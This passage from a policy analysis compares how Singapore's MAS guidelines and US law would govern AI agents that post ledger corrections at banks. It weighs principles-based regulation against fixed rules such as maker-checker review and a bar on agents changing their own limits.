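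Neither regime sets a dollar amount above which a person must approve an agent's corrections, and neither clearly forbids an agent to post small ones by itself. Under both, that permission would be harder to justify as the amounts grew. The bank would have to show a Singapore supervisor that the agent's rating reflected its new autonomy, and show a US auditor that code enforced the limits and that somebody would detect a run of wrong entries.

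For each correction, the bank could keep a single file that serves regulators in both countries. It would contain the two original records, the documents the agent opened, the model version, the proposed entry, the result of the fixed check, and the analyst's decision. Storing the files would cost little, but the bank would spend more on having people read enough of them to find out whether the agent and its reviewers are doing their jobs.

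The American duties in the table are mostly law and already apply, while the Singapore guidelines are expectations with later dates. Comparing only new AI guidance would leave out those American duties and make Singapore look strict and the United States permissive. Company law also requires Singapore's banks to keep proper accounts, so they must maintain their ledgers before 2028 too.

### Fixed rules or silence

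The argument for saying little about agents is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. MAS took almost 11 months to turn its draft into final guidelines, and the last start date will come nearly three years after the draft. A rule written for the models of November 2025 would have described obsolete technology well before banks had to follow it. It could also have required a control that later proved ineffective, such as using a second agent to check the first.

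MAS used a version of this argument to support principles. Its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, said principles let institutions manage risk proportionately as AI evolves, according to Fintech News Singapore. The industry largely agreed. Tan reports that MAS found "strong support" for principles in its consultation, and ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities firms, strongly supported the aim of responsible adoption. Firms have an interest in flexible requirements, so their support is weak evidence that principles will prevent errors.

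When regulators don't say what they will accept, a cautious bank may keep people on work that an agent could safely do, while a bolder one may treat the exclusion as permission. Two examiners may judge the same agent differently. After a large loss, a bank may also discover that its supervisor had considered some control obvious. Large banks can pay lawyers and former examiners to estimate what supervisors will accept, but smaller ones will find that harder.

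The argument that rules become outdated is much weaker against rules about responsibility than against rules that name a technology. Maker-checker, for example, can apply to an agent as well as to a clerk. A requirement that no agent can change its own limits would probably last as long. US regulators could issue a few expectations of this kind without predicting what models will be able to do in 2028.

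Singapore shows that this is possible, but its principles also leave banks guessing. A bank that must test "in proportion" to risk still does not know whether 500 past breaks are enough or it needs 5,000, or what share of errors its reviewers should catch. Supervisors could reduce this uncertainty by publishing anonymized examples of agents they had examined, with the error rates, the limits and the reasons for accepting or rejecting them. They could replace these examples every year as the technology changed, much faster than they could rewrite a rule.
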